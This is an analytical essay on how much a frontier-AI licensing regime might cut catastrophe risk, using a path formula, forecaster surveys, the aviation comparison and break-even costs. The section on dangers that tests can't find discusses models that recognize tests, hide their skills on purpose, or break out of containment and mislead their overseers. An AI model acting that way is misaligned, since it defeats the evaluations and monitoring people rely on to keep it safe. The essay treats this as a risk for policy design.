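The weak review detects 30% of misuse dangers and 10% of loss-of-control dangers, and half of its detections lead to an effective response. The third license also covers 80% of internal use, where it detects 30% of dangers and 60% of detections lead to a fix or a halt. The fourth doubles the detection rate for loss-of-control dangers, both inside the company and after release. The last keeps detection at 30% but adds standards that are assumed to cut the risk on every covered path by 20%.

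What a license covers limits how much risk it can remove. Even with perfect tests and enforcement, a license for releases alone would remove only 45% of the risk, and one that also covered internal use would remove 69%.

Responding effectively to more of what the tests find would reduce risk about as much as improving the tests. If every detection led to an effective response, the third license would remove 29% of the risk instead of 19%, with the same detection rate.

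Standards add more when they reduce dangers that the review would miss. The formula assumes that they reduce detectable and undetectable dangers equally. If they only fix flaws that reviewers would have caught anyway, the last license removes about 20% of the risk instead of 29%, hardly more than the review alone would.

### Which inputs have evidence behind them

The older regimes are most informative about *a*, the chance of an effective response. Regulators were slow to act against several products already in use, so *a* should not be set close to 1. The example uses 0.7 because holding back a product before it goes on sale is easier. But the famous cases may make regulators seem slower than they usually are, because few people remember the times when a regulator acted promptly and nothing happened.

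The response to a failed review also has to fix the problem. Suppose a developer submits a dangerous model up to three times, making only superficial changes after each failure. If each review independently has a 60% chance of catching the danger, the model has a 78% chance of eventually passing.

Past regulation gives a rough range for g, the effect of standards. Random workplace inspections cut injuries by 3% to 10%, and certification may cut fatal accidents in small aircraft by 20% to 70%. A value of 20% for AI is within that range, but those rules covered saws, fuel systems and other things that engineers understood well.

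Coverage depends mainly on how the law is worded and who develops frontier models. In the example, foreign and stolen models have their own path, so the 10% not covered for releases represents developers that fall below the law's thresholds or ignore the law.

The detection rates are much closer to guesses. Tests of dangerous skills are good enough to make the 60% rate for misuse believable, but little evidence supports the 30% rate for loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or self-improvement, or even cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Under the framework, a government testing center would develop these methods later, together with the companies whose models it would test.

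The weights are also guesses, and the estimate depends heavily on them. If 20% of the risk still falls outside the regime, but misuse accounts for only 5%, loss of control after release for 30% and internal use for 45%, the release-only license removes 8% of the total risk instead of 15%. If misuse accounts for 60% and the other two for 10% each, it removes 25%. People who disagree about what makes AI dangerous will therefore disagree about how much risk the license removes, even if they agree on how well its tests work.

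### What experts and forecasters have estimated

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much a frontier-model license would reduce total catastrophe risk. Existing estimates cover stricter regimes, single dangers or vaguer outcomes.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In its example, three companies race through 18 months of very fast progress with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40%, an efficacy of 47%. These figures are the group's judgment, not measurements. The regime is also stronger than most of the licenses in the table, because a cap on risk would restrict development as well as release.

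Gan also considers a lower starting risk of 25% and assumes that the regime would reduce it to 10%, an efficacy of 60%. The regime cuts the underlying monthly danger by about 63% in both cases, but efficacy is lower when the danger is high because a world that escapes one catastrophe may well suffer another soon afterward.

The path formula ignores this effect, and the omission makes little difference when the yearly probability is small. But if the chance of catastrophe over the whole period were 75%, cutting the danger by 15% throughout would reduce that chance only to 69%. Measured by the relative drop in that chance, the release-only license would have an efficacy of 8%.

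Forecasters have studied misuse more carefully. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put this at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. That estimate fell back to 0.4% if governments kept model weights private, developers protected their models against jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

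Together, these measures remove 68% of the risk in that scenario and almost 90% of the part that AI adds. Applying the 68% reduction to the whole misuse path would raise the estimated efficacy of the release-only license from 15% to about 24%. That estimate is too high, because a license for AI models would not screen DNA orders. The experts were also told to assume that the safeguards were in place, whereas a licensing authority would have to find out whether they worked.

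Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A later trial measured how much language models improve people's laboratory skills, and superforecasters predicted its results better than biosecurity and virology experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. That is a reason to give superforecasters' views at least as much weight as the experts'.

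*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports a smaller exercise on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable. About 20 people took part, and five or six answered each question. They gave a 90% chance that AI agents would improve the software built around them. This fell to 67% if the law stopped models from calling themselves through their own programming interfaces, and to 60% if it also banned the publication of powerful models, which are relative reductions of 26% and 33%. Participants also considered licenses for large data centers but did not estimate their effect on risk.

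Two larger surveys are hard to convert into an estimate of efficacy. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts rated 27 measures. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that outside audits before deployment would be effective. But a measure could score 100% even if every expert expected it to remove only 5% of the risk. Agreement was slightly higher for reporting incidents and sharing security information, at 70% to 91%, which fits the importance of learning from near misses in nuclear power and aviation.

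*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. The experts expected practical, cost-effective efforts by governments and companies to lower average severity by only 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. They still gave every risk at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, and gave dangerous AI capabilities 12%. They evidently did not expect ordinary regulation to come close to eliminating the danger, although severity scores can't be converted into a share of risk.

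The most optimistic figure comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he guessed that very good responsible scaling policies could cut the risk tenfold, an efficacy of 90%. Under such a policy, a developer tests for dangerous capabilities and pauses if its protections are inadequate. In the discussion below the post, Christiano explained that the figure assumed international regulation, and standards that would flag more than 90% of unsafe cases.

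A critic in the same discussion thought strong regulation might cut the risk by about 20%. The critic had also forecast that a strong international treaty would reduce the risk from 60% to 50%, but withdrew that forecast in March 2026.

They disagreed mainly about what happens after tests find a problem. The critic expected even perfect tests to lead to a pause of a few years at most, and thought that making advanced AI safe might take much longer. In the formula, d is then high and a is low. With full coverage, 95% detection (d) and a 20% chance of an effective response (a), the license removes 19% of the risk. Christiano replied that good policies would require a longer pause if the problem proved that hard, and gave perhaps a 50% chance that the world could hold off for many years even if nobody could solve it. Whether a license removes 20% or 90% of the risk may therefore depend more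 on a government's willingness to keep a profitable technology off the market than on the quality of the tests.

### The comparison with aviation

Supporters of licensing can point out that the risk of dying on an airline flight fell by 97% between 1968–1977 and 2018–2022. If regulated industries can become that much safer, reducing catastrophe risk by 15% or even 29% looks unambitious.

But much of that improvement came from five decades of investigating crashes. AI developers can learn from small incidents but may get few chances to learn from large ones.

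The comparison does show that the inputs can improve a lot over time. Suppose an international agreement brought 95% of all the risk under the license, including the part now outside it. Suppose also that tests detected 90% of dangers, 90% of detections led to an effective response, and standards cut the risk in half. The license would then remove 86% of the risk. The formula allows this, but all four numbers would have to become far better than anyone has shown for AI, and do so before the first catastrophe.

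### Dangers that tests can't find

Pessimists, by contrast, object that a license would do almost nothing about the danger that matters most if the most dangerous models recognize tests and pass them.

A simple way to test this is to assume there is no chance of detecting loss of control, either inside the company or after release. The license covering releases and internal use then removes 11% of the total risk, all of it from misuse. Tests can still find the danger of misuse, unless the model also deliberately hides its skills. The share removed gets close to zero only if misuse is a small part of the risk. If misuse accounts for 5% of the total, the license removes about 2%.

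Even that assumes the license has no effect on how developers work. Isolating models during tests, protecting their weights from theft and monitoring what they do can help even when no one knows which models are dangerous. Suppose misuse is 5% of the risk, loss of control after release is 30% and internal use is 45%. If standards cut each of these risks by 20%, the license removes about 15% of the total, even if its tests never detect a model that might escape control.

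So hidden dangers are a strong objection to a license that depends on passing tests, but a weaker one to a license that requires containment. Containment could still fail if a model were skilled enough to break out or mislead the people watching it. In that case, g would shrink as models improved, and the pessimists would eventually be right.

### Side effects

Three side effects could make the net reduction smaller. A license could cause deaths by delaying models that would have sped up medical research or helped defenders repair software. Development could move to countries with laxer rules, though the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to copy or steal. Officials and customers could also trust licensed models too much, and if that raised the remaining risk by 18%,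 it would cancel the benefit of a license that removed 15% of the original risk.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes policies that do little to slow the spread of existing AI and do not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. A license with poor coverage could easily put cautious companies at a disadvantage, because developers that complied would fall behind those that did not.

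Developers might also respond to better safety by moving faster. Gan's model has three competing labs that divide their computing power between capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But better safety lets each lab take more risk to get ahead, so the labs raise the share of computing power they devote to capabilities from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%.

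When Gan tries larger improvements, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. With an offset of that size, a license that would otherwise remove 15% of catastrophe risk would remove 10% or 11%.

A license might also slow the race between developers if it made all of them wait. In the model, a shared limit on speed lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, a far larger drop than better safety research produces. If just one of the three labs slows to that pace, the chance falls to 57%. These figures depend on assumed inputs, including the 75%, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size. But they suggest that a license's effect on the pace of development could matter as much as the flaws it finds.

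### How likely a catastrophe must be

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers how much a society should pay to reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe to zero, which no license would do. The paper cites forecasts on the website Metaculus that put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. A license that removed 15% of the AI risk would lower the total by less than half a percentage point.

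By the break-even formula, a license that removes 15% of the risk needs a catastrophe to be 6.7 times as likely as a perfect measure with the same cost would. Suppose the license costs $20 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion:

| Share of risk removed | Yearly probability at which the license pays for itself |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02% |
| 47% | 0.04% |
| 29% | 0.07% |
| 15% | 0.13% |
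| 5% | 0.40% |

Participants in the 2023 Metaculus workshop estimated a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, or roughly 0.3% a year. At that probability, the license that removes 15% of the risk is worth its cost, unlike the one that removes 5%.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, objects to relying on numbers like these. The break-even method partly avoids the problem because it only requires judging whether the probability is above a threshold. But the threshold depends on the license's efficacy, which is at least as uncertain. Someone sure that the yearly probability is between 0.1% and 0.3% still can't tell whether a license is worthwhile without knowing whether it removes 5% of the risk or 29%.

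The threshold depends just as much on the license's cost. The $20 billion might cover tests, staff and the companies' paperwork. If delays also deprived the public of $180 billion a year in benefits from AI, the threshold for the 15% license would rise from 0.13% to 1.3%. A quick review might then be better than a thorough one, even if it missed more problems.

A larger loss, by contrast, lowers the probability at which a license pays for itself. Jones (2025) notes in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, $100 trillion corresponds to 10 million deaths. The death of everyone in the United States would be a loss about 34 times as large, so even the license that removes only 5% of the risk would pay for itself at a yearly probability of about 0.012%. For people who take extinction seriously,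 efficacy therefore matters more for judging whether another measure would remove more of the risk than for deciding whether a license is worth $20 billion.
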